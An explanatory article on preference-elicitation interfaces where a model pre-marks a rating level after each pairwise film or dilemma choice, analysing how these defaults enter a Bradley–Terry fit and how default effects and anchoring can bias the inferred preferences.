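# Preference Elicitation with a Level Pre-Selected by a Model: Defaults, Anchoring and Validity

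## What is a pre-selected preference level?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value, either by asking them or by observing what they choose. Some recent interfaces combine the two. A person chooses between two options, software infers from the choice how much that person cares about certain qualities, and the interface then marks the inferred answer on a rating scale. This marked answer is the pre-selected level, or default, and the interface records it unless the person changes it.

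Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested such an interface in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses, one on films and one on moral dilemmas. In the film experiment, 449 people each saw twenty pairs of films and clicked the film in each pair that they would rather watch right now. For 146 of them, every click opened a panel beneath the two films. The panel named three qualities, each with a five-step scale ("skip", "not into", "indifferent", "like", "love"). One step on each scale was already highlighted, and participants could move the highlight to any other step before submitting the panel. An introductory screen had told them that the model would show its reading of their choice and mark a level for them to adjust.

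Suppose a participant picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, which the study's software gives as examples of high and low emotional depth. The panel might then appear with "love" marked for emotional depth and "not into" marked for humor. The software sets these levels by how far the chosen film exceeds the rejected one on each quality, so two people who make the same choice see the same marks, even if their earlier choices differed.

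The feedback panel is the part of the screen that shows these inferences and takes the participant's response. Each named quality is a preference dimension. The film study used ten dimensions, including humor intensity, suspense, visual spectacle and family-friendly content. A language model produced them by listing reasons someone might prefer one film to another and then condensing the reasons into themes. The panel shows the three dimensions on which the two films being compared differ most. For moral dilemmas, the steps run from "downplay" to "prioritize". In both experiments, another group got a simpler panel that only let them affirm or remove a statement such as "You value Tradition Adherence".

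### Why a choice alone is not enough

Two films differ in many ways at once, and a click on one of them does not show which difference mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she likes small classes and a liberal arts curriculum. Nobody would guess that she prefers names early in the alphabet, although that would also explain her choice. People draw on a lifetime of knowledge about why others choose things. A standard statistical model lacks that knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom the paper cites, call the general difficulty the "inversion problem", because the observer has to infer a state of mind from behavior that habit, impulse and circumstance also shape.

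A preference model is a statistical model that predicts a person's choices from weights on the features of the options. The usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and developers also use it when they train language models on human comparisons. Each option gets a score, u, which is the sum of its features multiplied by the person's weights. With two features, the score of film a is u(a) = (weight on humor × humor of a) + (weight on action × action of a). The probability that the person chooses a over b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

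P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To learn someone's weights, an algorithm searches for the weights that make their observed choices most probable.

Film A has one point more humor and one point more action than film B, and the person picks A. The table shows how likely each of four quite different people was to pick A. It also shows a second pair, in which film C has one point more humor than film D but one point less action.

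| Weight on humor | Weight on action | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 95% |

The first choice cannot distinguish between someone who loves comedy, someone who loves action, and someone who dislikes action but tolerates it for the jokes. The second pair does better, but a single answer is weak evidence because even a pure action fan picks the comedy about a quarter of the time. With enough well-arranged pairs, we would be able to estimate the weights from choices alone.

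This would take too many pairs. Wojtowicz and colleagues start with 4,096 numbers describing each film, and they have twenty choices per person. Restricting the model to ten named dimensions makes the task far more manageable, but they must still estimate ten weights from twenty either-or answers. The dimensions also overlap somewhat. On an index where 1 means that a dimension varies independently of the other nine, humor intensity scores 0.74.

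### Why fill in the answer

The obvious remedy is to ask people which quality mattered. An interface could ask this with a blank panel, meaning the same panel with no level pre-selected. There are three reasons to pre-select a level instead.

One reason to pre-select a level is to reduce effort. Each session had sixty ratings, covering three dimensions for each of twenty pairs, and took a median of about ten minutes. If the panel is already filled in, participants only have to change the marks that are wrong. It is also easier to react to a proposal than to come up with an answer. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, studied twelve people using a system that builds small web applications on request and places prompts for possible changes inside them. For 63% of the preferences they rated, participants said that seeing the prompt had given them the idea. These preferences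 were about page design, so the figure does not transfer to tastes in film, but it suggests how much people may rely on what a screen shows them.

The second reason is that a marked level shows people what the model has inferred about them. They can read and dispute a statement such as "You love emotional depth", unlike the list of numbers that makes up a fitted model. This is the central argument that Wojtowicz and colleagues make for their method.

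A visible level lets people correct the model, which matters because such inferences are often poor. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built a chatbot interface called LEARN, which estimates a user's preferences from the wording of their messages, such as whether they lean toward luxury or budget options. Its final estimate pointed the same way as participants' own ratings in 57% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The study had only fourteen participants and used a deliberately simple prototype, so the result is weak evidence about better systems. It does show that an inference can look precise on the screen while being barely more accurate than a guess.

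Of these reasons, only saving effort requires marking a level in advance. An interface could print its inference in a sentence beside an empty scale, and the inference would be just as visible and open to correction.

Other systems also show users the preferences they have inferred, and let users edit them to varying degrees. LEARN displays its estimate as a percentage, such as "40% budget", but users can change it only by writing further messages, and two participants said they wanted to adjust it directly. Kim and colleagues' system tints any value it has assumed, such as a weekly budget, and lets the user edit it in place. It also builds a profile of how each person likes to be asked, and the researchers showed three participants their own profiles as sliders. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) complains that research on training AI from human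 feedback tends to treat such design choices as implementation details, although they affect the quality of the feedback.

### What an unchanged level can mean

Suppose the panel pre-selects "like" for humor and a participant submits it unchanged. She may enjoy funny films and would have marked "like" on a blank panel. She may have no particular view and see no reason to change the mark. Or she may have clicked through to the next pair without reading. In each case, the interface records "like" and the preference model receives the same number.

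For a participant with no view on humor in films, the right level is "indifferent", which the model counts as zero. If she leaves the pre-selected "like" in place, the data will show a mild preference for more humor that she doesn't have.

She may also have noticed the mark, disagreed with it slightly and not thought it worth a click. Kim and colleagues found eleven changes that their participants had wanted but never asked for in any way, and one participant explained being "too lazy to edit that". A participant in the chatbot study admitted to ignoring the displayed percentage altogether. On a five-point scale from annoying to welcome, Kim and colleagues' participants gave the prompts they had left alone an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.98 for the prompts they had acted on. Some had looked at the alternatives and decided they liked what was already there. Others valued a prompt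 because it made them think, even though they chose none of its options.

None of this gives a rate for the film panel, because the prompts in that system mostly concerned the layout and content of a page, and users could carry on without submitting anything. It does show that inaction on a screen is a poor guide to what the person thought. The default's influence in the film panel is unknown because Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report how often participants kept or changed the marked levels, and none of their groups saw a blank panel. They set out to learn whether the method predicts choices better and whether people like the results, not to measure the default's influence.

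Acceptance means submitting the pre-selected level unchanged, for whatever reason. An override means changing or removing the level before submitting. Agreement means the participant would have given the same level on a blank panel. An interface can log acceptance and overrides but not agreement, because a participant can answer a question for the first time only once, either with a pre-selected level or on a blank panel.

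Agreement in this sense requires more than feeling that one agrees. A participant may consider a pre-selected "like" and sincerely find it about right. But if she would have marked "indifferent" without the suggestion, the default has changed her answer, and she has accepted the level without agreeing with it.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on an answer, and it also affects people who change the pre-selected level. Suppose the panel marks "love" for action intensity, and a participant would have chosen "indifferent" on a blank panel. He sees that "love" is too strong, moves the mark down one step to "like", and submits. Although he has overridden the default, his answer is still one step higher than it would have been. A second participant who would also have chosen "indifferent" but submits "love" unchanged has accepted the default without agreeing with it, which produces an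 error of two steps.

Answers can lean toward the defaults even when hardly anyone accepts one. This will happen if many people correct the panel only part of the way, as the first participant did. His answer would still count as an override. A high override rate therefore shows that people are reading the panel and are willing to contradict it, but it doesn't show that the defaults had no effect on their answers.

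Pre-selected levels matter because they can affect validity, the degree to which the inferred weights reflect what the person values rather than how the question was asked. Suppose a researcher splits a large group of film viewers at random, gives half of them blank panels and the other half panels with levels already marked, and fits a preference model to each half. If the second half appears to care more about visual spectacle, the difference comes from the marked levels and not from what the viewers valued beforehand.

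The blank panel is a reference point here, not a measure of a person's true tastes. It also frames the question, since software picked its three dimensions and someone else named its five steps. If people had no settled view until the screen asked for one, as Kim and colleagues' participants often reported about page design, there may be no earlier preference for their answer to match. A comparison with a blank panel can still show how much of an answer came from the mark.

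## How does the pre-selected level enter the inferred preferences?

When a participant submits the panel, the software turns each level into a number, averages the numbers, and pulls the fitted weights toward the average. Since the marked levels come from the participant's choice, the same choice can affect the weights twice, directly through the preference model and again through the panel. How much this matters depends on details in the paper and appendices by Wojtowicz and colleagues.

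### From two options to a marked level

The ten dimensions start as names with short descriptions. To turn these into numbers the software can use, the researchers have the language model that produced them compare options two at a time and judge, for example, which of two films is funnier. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers keep a judgment only if both runs agree. A Bradley–Terry model converts these judgments into a humor score for each film. A regression then finds the direction in the space of the 4,096 numbers describing each film that best tracks those scores. The software can use this direction to place any film on the humor dimension with a single number.

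For each choice, the software subtracts the rejected option's position from the chosen option's position on each of the ten dimensions. The difference is x(t, k), where t is the choice and k is the dimension. If x is positive, the person chose the option with more of that quality. The software divides the absolute value of each difference by a constant that puts the dimensions on a comparable scale, and displays the three dimensions with the largest results.

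The five levels come from the distribution of such differences across the whole pool of pairs. The researchers include every difference in both directions, because the order of the films is arbitrary, and divide the distribution into five equal parts at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. Each part is a level, represented by the difference at its midpoint (the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 90th percentile). The panel then marks the level that x(t, k) falls into.

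The actual values differ by dimension. If the differences follow a normal curve and we measure them in standard deviations, the scale looks like this:

| Chosen option minus rejected option | Level for films | Level for dilemmas | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.84 | skip | downplay | −1.28 |
| −0.84 to −0.25 | not into | underweight | −0.52 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | indifferent | neutral | 0 |
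| 0.25 to 0.84 | like | value | 0.52 |
| Above 0.84 | love | prioritize | 1.28 |

So a participant who picks a film that is 1.1 units more emotional and 0.6 units less funny than the other film would see "love" for emotional depth and "not into" for humor, if both qualities are among the three shown.

### From answers to weights

On the five-step panel, the software records the value of the level that the participant submits. On the simpler panel, it records the value of the level named in the statement if she affirms it, and zero if she removes it.

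At the end of the session, the software averages each dimension's recorded values over the panels where it appeared. A dimension that never appeared gets zero. These ten values form the raw feedback prior, p_raw.

These averages are on the scale of differences between options, while the weights of a preference model are on another and usually larger scale. To bring the two into line, the software first fits the weights to the choices alone. It then stretches or shrinks the raw prior until both lists of numbers have the same length, where length means the square root of the sum of the squares:

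p = p_raw × (length of the choice-only weights ÷ length of p_raw)

The last step is a second fit, this time with the prior. Let w be the ten weights. In this notation, the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person actually made is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t))), where s(t) = Σₖ w(k) × x(t, k)

Apart from constant factors, the software looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

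−Σₜ log P(t) + μ × Σₖ (w(k) − p(k))² + λ × Σₖ w(k)²

The first term is small when the weights make the observed choices probable. The middle term grows as the weights move away from the feedback prior, and the prior strength μ sets how quickly. The panel has no influence when μ is zero. With a very large μ, the weights equal the prior and the choices matter only through the prior's length. The last term keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there is little data.

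In the live experiments, μ was 2.0 for moral dilemmas and 1.0 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose these values to keep the on-screen summaries cautious. For their main accuracy test, they tuned μ afterwards on other participants' data. They also tried four other ways of turning the words into numbers, including one that keeps only the sign, so that "like" and "love" count the same, and one that counts only the two extreme levels. The algorithm therefore relies on several judgments about how much each word on the panel counts, which participants do not see.

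### What the model learns if a participant accepts every level

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not discuss the case in which someone submits all sixty marks unchanged. The analysis below, including the four effects of the design and the worked examples, is based on their published procedure and is not a finding of theirs.

The software could have computed all sixty values before the participant saw a panel, because each depends only on the pair and the click. The raw prior for a dimension is the average of x(t, k), rounded to one of five values, over the panels where that dimension appeared.

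This is close to a quantity that the choice-only fit already uses. Start with all the weights at zero, so that the model gives every choice a 50% chance, and ask how quickly the log-probability of the observed choices rises as the weight on dimension k increases. For a single choice, the rate is x(t, k) × (1 − P(t)). At zero weights P(t) is one half, so over the whole session the rate is

½ × Σₜ x(t, k)

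The list of these rates is the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which a fitting algorithm would take its first step away from zero. A fit that penalized large weights very heavily would hardly get beyond that step, so its weights would be roughly proportional to the gradient. If a participant accepts everything, the feedback prior therefore resembles a crude, heavily penalized fit to her choices.

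The resemblance is not exact. Rounding makes a gap of three units count the same as a gap of one, and the panel leaves out the seven smaller differences in each pair. The software also takes an average instead of the sum used in the gradient, which favors dimensions that rarely appear. A dimension that appears twice, with "love" both times, gets an average of 1.28. One that appears ten times, with nine "love" and one "skip", gets 1.02, although the choices contain much more evidence about it.

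Whether the evidence is counted twice depends on whether the participant agreed with the pre-selected levels. If she did, she has supplied new evidence that happens to match the old. If she clicked through without considering them, her choices enter the fit twice, once as choices and again as levels recorded as her own statements. The clearest sign of this problem is a participant who accepts "love" for humor on one panel and "skip" on another, since both can hardly describe her general taste.

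Statisticians have long disputed the use of data twice, though not always clearly. *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (2017) concedes that the expression has no really precise meaning. *Comment* (2007), published in *Statistical Science*, asks for a definition and points out that critics have objected even to harmless steps, such as computing a distribution and then reading off its peak. The unread panel is less harmless. It resembles centering the prior on the likelihood. *Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"* (2008), part of a dispute about particle physics, quotes a passage that calls this practice "a quite problematic double use of the data".

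A milder double use occurs even when participants answer every panel with care. The prior takes its length from the choice-only fit, so the choices help to set the prior that later adjusts them. Statisticians call such methods empirical Bayes. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) objects that they treat an estimated quantity as known and so ignore its uncertainty. The methods also have defenders, and even a critical paper on reconstructing the histories of species, *Implications of uniformly distributed, empirically informed priors for phylogeographical model selection* (2014), grants that using data twice often moves an estimate closer to the true value. It opposes an empirical prior for comparing models because the method gives misplaced confidence in the conclusions.

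For the film panel, we should likewise separate the weights from the confidence placed in them. If the accepted levels were a perfect copy of the choice-only fit, pointing in exactly the same direction, rescaling would make the two identical, and the second fit would return the same weights for any value of μ. The copy's flaws distort the weights, and the most important flaw is how it handles qualities that occur together.

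A hypothetical viewer likes action and is indifferent to visual spectacle. She sees twelve pairs of films, and the films in each pair differ by one unit on both qualities. The film with more action is also more spectacular in eight pairs and less spectacular in the other four.

| Pairs | Picks the film with more action | Picks the other film |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in which it is also more spectacular | 6 | 2 |
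| 4 in which it is less spectacular | 3 | 1 |

She picks the film with more action three times out of four, whether or not it is also the more spectacular one. A fit to the choices alone, with λ at zero, correctly gives action a weight of 1.10 and spectacle a weight of 0. However, if both qualities appear every time, the panels show her nine "love" and three "skip" for action, and seven "love" and five "skip" for spectacle. If she accepts them all, the raw prior is 0.64 for action and 0.21 for spectacle. After rescaling and a second fit, with μ at 1 and the penalty halved as is conventional, the weights are 1.06 for action and 0.12 for spectacle.

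Spectacle gets credit in the marks because each quality is marked separately, and spectacular films often had the action she wanted. Only the four pairs that separate the two qualities can correct this, and the preference model uses them better than the panel does. If she had changed the spectacle marks to "indifferent", the panel would have confirmed the right answer. If she doesn't read the panel, it brings back some of the confusion that the named dimensions are meant to remove.

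Misplaced confidence did little direct harm in these experiments, because participants saw no margins of error on their weights. It would matter more in an extension that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, in which the software chooses each new pair to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. If the software counted unread marks as fresh evidence, it would underestimate that uncertainty and stop testing some qualities too early.

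### Why the usual default is an extreme level

Across all pairs and all ten dimensions, each of the five levels covers about a fifth of the differences. But the panel shows only the three largest differences in each pair, and large differences fall into the outer levels.

We can estimate how strong this selection is by assuming that the ten differences are independent, normally distributed and on a common scale after the division described above. Then 40% of all differences belong in "skip" or "love", but 93% of those that reach the panel do. "Indifferent" would appear as a default on fewer than one panel in ten thousand. The true share of extreme marks is probably lower than 93%, because the researchers deliberately included some pairs of similar films, for which all ten differences can be small. The direction of the effect does not depend on these assumptions.

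This can do harm because people may not have strong views about most qualities, as Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest. They gave each simulated participant strong preferences on two or three of the ten dimensions and none on the rest, which they considered consistent with the weights they had fitted to real people. On average, a viewer like that would be indifferent to more than two of the three qualities on a panel. To report her tastes accurately, she would have to move over forty of the sixty marks to "indifferent", the one level that is almost never pre-selected.

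A default saves effort only if it is often right. Here, it is usually wrong by two steps for the qualities a person does not care about. The error can also go in either direction, depending on which film she picks. If she does not care about humor, she may have to reject "love" on one panel and "skip" on the next.

### What "love" measures

The marked level is calculated only from the choice and the gap between the options, not from how much the person cares. Compare a mild comedy fan, with a weight of 1 on humor, and a devoted one, with a weight of 3. If two films are identical except that one is 1.5 units funnier, the mild fan picks the funnier film 82% of the time and the devoted fan 99% of the time. When they do, both see "love" marked. If the gap were half a unit, both would see "like", even though their tastes hadn't changed.

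Decision analysts know this problem well because they often have to ask people how important different criteria are. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a UK government manual, describes a criterion's weight as reflecting both how far the options differ on it and how much that difference matters. In its example, a buyer with a shortlist of five cars may regard price as very important in general. Price should still have little weight in this decision if the cars differ by only £200, and usually more if they differ by £2,000.

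The manual also describes a family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts more evenly than average, so the remaining difference is small. Out of 100 points, they give 15 to evenness and 30 to the £12 difference in price. To reach these numbers, the family needed to know the range of the options and judge what that range was worth to them, whereas the film panel's default contains only the range.

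An attentive participant can add the missing judgment by moving the mark, but she first has to decide what the scale refers to. "You love humor intensity" sounds like a claim about her general taste. Yet it appears right after a particular choice, and the way it changes from pair to pair makes sense only if it describes that choice. The practice phase may add to the ambiguity, because it trains participants to judge films rather than report their own tastes. In five trials before the main task, they say which of two films has more of a quality, and the software tells them whether they were right. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether this practice affects how people read the panel.

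Asking only about general taste does not solve the problem either. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the UK's Government Analysis Function warns against weights based only on a criterion's name. People may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the best and worst options are almost equally safe. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people compare how much they value moving from the worst to the best level on one criterion with how much they value doing so on another. It also criticizes ratings that mix up how well an option performs with how much anyone values that performance. The film panel's defaults have a similar fault because they describe a difference in performance in terms of taste.

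The mixture extends to the numeric values assigned to the words. The value of "love" is the 90th percentile of the differences on that dimension, so it is larger for qualities on which films vary more. Humor accounts for 2.18% of the total variation between films and survival scenarios for 1.06%. The spread in humor is therefore about 1.4 times as wide, and "love" for humor adds about 1.4 times as much to the average as "love" for survival scenarios.

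A weight, however, multiplies the difference between two films. Suppose a viewer marks both qualities "love" and means that a typical difference in humor matters to her as much as a typical difference in survival scenarios. Since the typical difference in humor is wider, her weight per unit of humor should be smaller, about 0.7 times her weight for survival scenarios, but the standard scheme makes it larger. Three of the alternative schemes that Wojtowicz and colleagues tried assign the same numbers to every dimension, which would make the two weights equal but would not make the humor weight smaller. The distortion is modest for films, and perhaps few viewers mean anything so exact by "love". But the scheme converts even a sincere, attentive answer into a weight in a way the participant cannot see.

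### What removing a statement records

On the affirm-or-remove panel, zero can stand for several different answers. A participant might remove "You love humor intensity" because she has no view on humor, because she dislikes it, or because she likes it but finds "love" too strong. Wojtowicz and colleagues' simulated participants also remove a statement when the quality is irrelevant to them or the direction is wrong.

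A viewer who strongly dislikes comedy might see humor on six panels, picking the funnier film four times for some other reason, such as its cast, and the less funny film twice. On the five-step panel, she could select "skip" every time, for an average of −1.28. On the simpler panel, she can only remove the four "love" statements and affirm the two "skip" statements, for an average of −0.43. The simpler panel therefore records her dislike only where she picked the less funny film. If she had picked the funnier film all six times, no combination of answers on that panel could have brought her average below zero, even though a correction would be most useful in that case.

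A milder fan's true level is "like", worth 0.52, but the panel only lets her keep the statement at 1.28 or remove it. Removing it gives the smaller error but erases a real preference.

The simpler panel still has an advantage if most people are indifferent to most qualities, because zero is then most often the right answer and people can give it with one click. The panel mainly disadvantages people whose choices misrepresent the direction of their taste.

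The final fit also treats zero as a value rather than as missing data. A removed statement is averaged in as zero, which weakens the effect of answers from other panels. A dimension that never appeared also gets a zero, so the second fit pulls its weight toward indifference even if the choices indicate a preference. With sixty marks for ten dimensions, a dimension should rarely be missed in a complete session, but this would be common in a session with only a few choices.

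### What rescaling removes and what it leaves

The software rescales the raw prior, p_raw, to a fixed length, which preserves only the proportions between dimensions. If the panel leads everyone to report half their true strength on every quality, p_raw and its length both halve, and the final prior is unchanged. The same is true of any influence that multiplies all of a person's averages by one positive factor.

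The same rescaling discards information when the person wanted to convey the overall strength of her preferences. Someone who marks "indifferent" everywhere except for one stray "like" has said that these qualities hardly matter to her. After rescaling, that one mark becomes the whole prior, with the same length as the choice-only weights.

Rescaling cannot correct an influence that shifts the reports toward some dimensions and away from others. Unread defaults usually have this effect. In an example with two qualities, humor and action each appear on six panels, the average for a dimension in a full session, and the values come from the normal curve in the table above.

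The panels pre-select "love" for humor four times and "skip" twice, so the defaults average (4 × 1.28 − 2 × 1.28) ÷ 6 = 0.43, while the participant's true level is "indifferent", or 0. For action, the panels pre-select "love" five times and "skip" once, so the defaults average 0.85, while her true level is "like", or 0.52.

If she accepts half of the panels unread and reports her true level on the others, the expected averages are 0.21 for humor and 0.69 for action. The ratio of humor to action is then 0.31, when it should be 0. The next table gives the results for other rates of unread acceptance.

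| Share accepted unread | Humor | Action | Humor ÷ action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Three quarters | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The ratio rises fastest at the start. When a quarter of the panels are unread, the distortion is already more than a third of what full acceptance would produce.

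To see the effect of rescaling, suppose the choice-only weights have a length of 1. The prior would be 0 for humor and 1 for action with accurate answers, but it is 0.30 for humor and 0.96 for action with half of the panels unread. Action's weight falls even though the participant's reported liking for it went up, because humor now takes up part of the fixed length.

A tilt of this size can reverse a prediction. If one film is two units funnier than its rival but has half a unit less action, the participant's true tastes would lead her to lean toward the rival, since she gains nothing from humor. The distorted prior alone favors the funnier film by about 0.1. In the complete fit, her choices would partly correct this error, depending on μ and on how clearly the choices separate the two qualities.

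If the six humor marks had split evenly between "love" and "skip", their average would have been zero. Accepting them would then have left the humor report at its true value, and rescaling would have removed the exaggeration in action. But if a viewer does not care about humor at all, so that the funnier film has a 50% chance of winning each of six choices, and the panel always marks an extreme level, the marks split evenly only 31% of the time. Their average is typically 0.40 away from zero, nearly as far as in the example. A longer session would reduce this error, but it would not help where humor regularly occurs together with something the viewer does want, because the defaults would keep leaning the same way.

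Anchoring can produce the same distortion even when the participant reads every panel. If the participant moves every mark toward her true level but stops halfway on average, the expected averages are again 0.21 for humor and 0.69 for action.

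## Why do people keep a level that was chosen for them?

Accepting a pre-selected level without reading it and correcting it only partly can distort the averages equally, but designers need to know which is more common because the remedies differ. A warning that the levels may be wrong won't help people who never look at them. Making the levels easier to change won't help if people think the model knows best.

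Defaults can influence choices even when changing them takes almost no effort. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors there. In the group whose default was to be a donor, 82% consented, compared with 42% in the group whose default was not to be one. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% consented. According to the blog Decision Science News, every participant had read the policy immediately before deciding and could change the default with one mouse click.

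The third group corresponds to a blank panel. Compared with that group, consent was 3 percentage points higher with the donor default and 37 points lower with the non-donor default. The donor default could only raise consent among the 21% who would otherwise have refused, and about a seventh of them consented. With the non-donor default, nearly half of the 79% who would otherwise have consented refused. A default's strength can therefore depend on its direction. A pre-selected "skip" may not influence people to the same degree as a pre-selected "love", although the film panel's algorithm treats them as equal and opposite.

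### Saving effort

Answering a survey question properly takes work, because respondents have to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that many respondents do less than this, and he called the behavior satisficing. Some go through all the steps carelessly and settle for the first acceptable answer. Others skip the memory search and the judgment, and pick an answer that looks easy to defend. Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard or the respondent is tired or uninterested.

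A marked level is the first answer a participant sees, and it is easy to defend because the software proposed it. Krosnick also counted agreeing with a statement regardless of its content as a form of satisficing. This kind of agreement is a particular risk for the simpler affirm-or-remove panel.

If people keep defaults to save effort, defaults should have the most effect when people are in a hurry. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested this with people who had just earned an extra ten cents and could give it to a children's cancer charity. In the first experiment, 122 participants took as long as they liked. The default made almost no difference overall, with 50% giving when donating was the default and 48% when keeping the money was. But the donation default increased giving among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who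 took more than 3.9 seconds.

People who respond quickly may differ in other ways from people who respond slowly, so the next two experiments assigned the time limit at random. The donations in these experiments were imaginary.

| Experiment | Time allowed | Gave when donating was the default | Gave when keeping the money was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | 2 seconds | 73% | 31% | +42 points |
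| Second | Unlimited | 50% | 57% | −7 points |
| Third (222 people) | 2 seconds | 86% | 32% | +54 points |
| Third | Unlimited | 74% | 57% | +17 points |

Neither difference under unlimited time was statistically significant. A preregistered fourth experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 637 people, varied the time limit separately from whether participants knew about it. White and colleagues report that short limits strengthened the default effect even when participants did not know about them.

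Some participants may have wanted to switch but run out of time, since two seconds is barely enough to move a cursor. White and colleagues raise this possibility. The film panel has no such cutoff, so the result applies there mainly to people who choose to rush. These people may not be rare, because the median film session lasted about ten minutes, including the practice trials and final questions, which left less than thirty seconds for each choice and its three marks. However, that median also covers the group that saw no panels.

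The evidence is mixed on whether people who take longer to decide are less likely to keep a default. In *Defaults and cognitive effort*, Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2023) ran an experimental insurance market where defaults strongly affected purchases when people decided at their own pace. Those who took longer were more likely to move away from the default. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found no such link in a choice between light bulbs. The faster half of participants kept the default 57% of the time and the slower half 62%, not a significant difference. White and colleagues object that even the faster half took more than twenty seconds on average, so nobody was really rushed. But they also cite an experiment by Van Gestel and colleagues in which mental load did not make participants more likely to keep the default.

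Effort may therefore matter most in very quick decisions. If it matters on the film panel, participants should tend to leave small errors alone and correct large ones completely. Moving a mark by four steps takes no more clicks than moving it by one, so a participant who is saving effort has no reason to stop halfway.

Better defaults could make people less careful. In *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin (2012) study what they call the "drop out effect", which puts the benefit of a high-quality default at risk. On the film panel, the more often the marks are right, the less a participant gains from checking the next one. Participants could therefore correct an accurate model less often on the panels where it is wrong.

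### Reading the mark as advice

People may also keep a default because they think someone had a good reason for setting it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this idea in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. People who were willing to be donors were more likely to think that enrollment should be the default. Other participants, when they learned which default a policymaker had set, took it as a sign of what the policymaker thought people should do. Following the default could therefore be sensible for someone who respected the policymaker's opinion.

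If this explanation is right, a default should lose its influence when people distrust whoever set it. White and colleagues cite research by Brown and Krishna on consumers choosing products such as keyboards, computers and vacation packages. When the consumers were skeptical, the default had the opposite of its usual effect.

In the film panel, the implied recommendation is the model's prediction about the participant, for example that she loves emotional depth. If she takes this as information, she may choose a level between the prediction and her own impression. The pre-selected level should influence her most on qualities she has never thought about, such as "adventure scope", and least on those she already has a firm opinion about.

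Her trust in the model may also change during the session, because contradictory marks for the same quality make the model look unreliable as a judge of her general taste. Participants who treat the marks as advice should accept fewer as they see more contradictions, while participants who are saving effort should accept more as they tire. Changes in the acceptance rate over the twenty panels could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, unless both effects are present and cancel out.

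### Treating the level as already one's own

A third explanation starts from the finding that people are more reluctant to give something up than eager to acquire it. If a default feels like something they already have, changing it means accepting a loss. Dinner and colleagues propose a mechanism in which people first look for reasons to keep what they have, and the reasons they find make the opposing ones harder to recall. Psychologists call this account query theory because it treats a decision as a series of questions that people answer from memory.

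In the light bulb experiments, participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their renovated home with either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or expensive, efficient fluorescent ones, and was offering to switch to the other type without charging for labor. In the first experiment, 44% of participants chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

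Before choosing, participants wrote down their thoughts. They tended to start with the advantages of the installed bulb or the drawbacks of the alternative, and they listed more thoughts of this kind. The order and number of these thoughts statistically accounted for the effect of the default. Participants also rated how far they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes and how far they had picked the easier option, but neither rating predicted whether they kept the default. This is only weak evidence against those explanations, because people may not know or admit why they chose something.

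The listed thoughts could also have been justifications for a decision that participants had already made, so Dinner and colleagues controlled the order in which participants listed their reasons in the third experiment. When participants first listed reasons for the installed bulb, the default shifted their choices by 39 percentage points. When they first listed reasons for the other bulb, the shift was 7 points and not statistically significant. These figures are imprecise because the experiment had 126 people in four groups, but they suggest that the order of thoughts can cause the effect.

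It is less clear that people feel they own a highlighted step on a rating scale, because it has only just appeared on the screen, whereas the bulbs were already in the ceiling. But the mark also describes the participant, and people may not want to give up a flattering description. A participant in the dilemma experiment might keep "prioritize" for moral integrity but reject "downplay". If ownership matters, participants should keep flattering marks more often than equally inaccurate unflattering ones. Vanity could also lead them to choose flattering levels on a blank panel, so the comparison would need a blank panel as well.

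### Starting from the mark and stopping too soon

The accounts above mostly concern people who keep the default, but anchoring also affects people who change it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The researchers had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The number looked random to participants, so they could hardly have taken it as advice.

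Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In 2006, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported experiments on why this happens, and found that people tend to stop as soon as they reach a plausible value. Suppose a participant would be comfortable with either "indifferent" or "like" for suspense. If the panel marks "love", he moves down and stops at "like", and if it marks "skip", he moves up and stops at "indifferent". Both answers seem fine to him, so the default determines which one he gives. A participant who finds only one level acceptable would choose it whatever the default.

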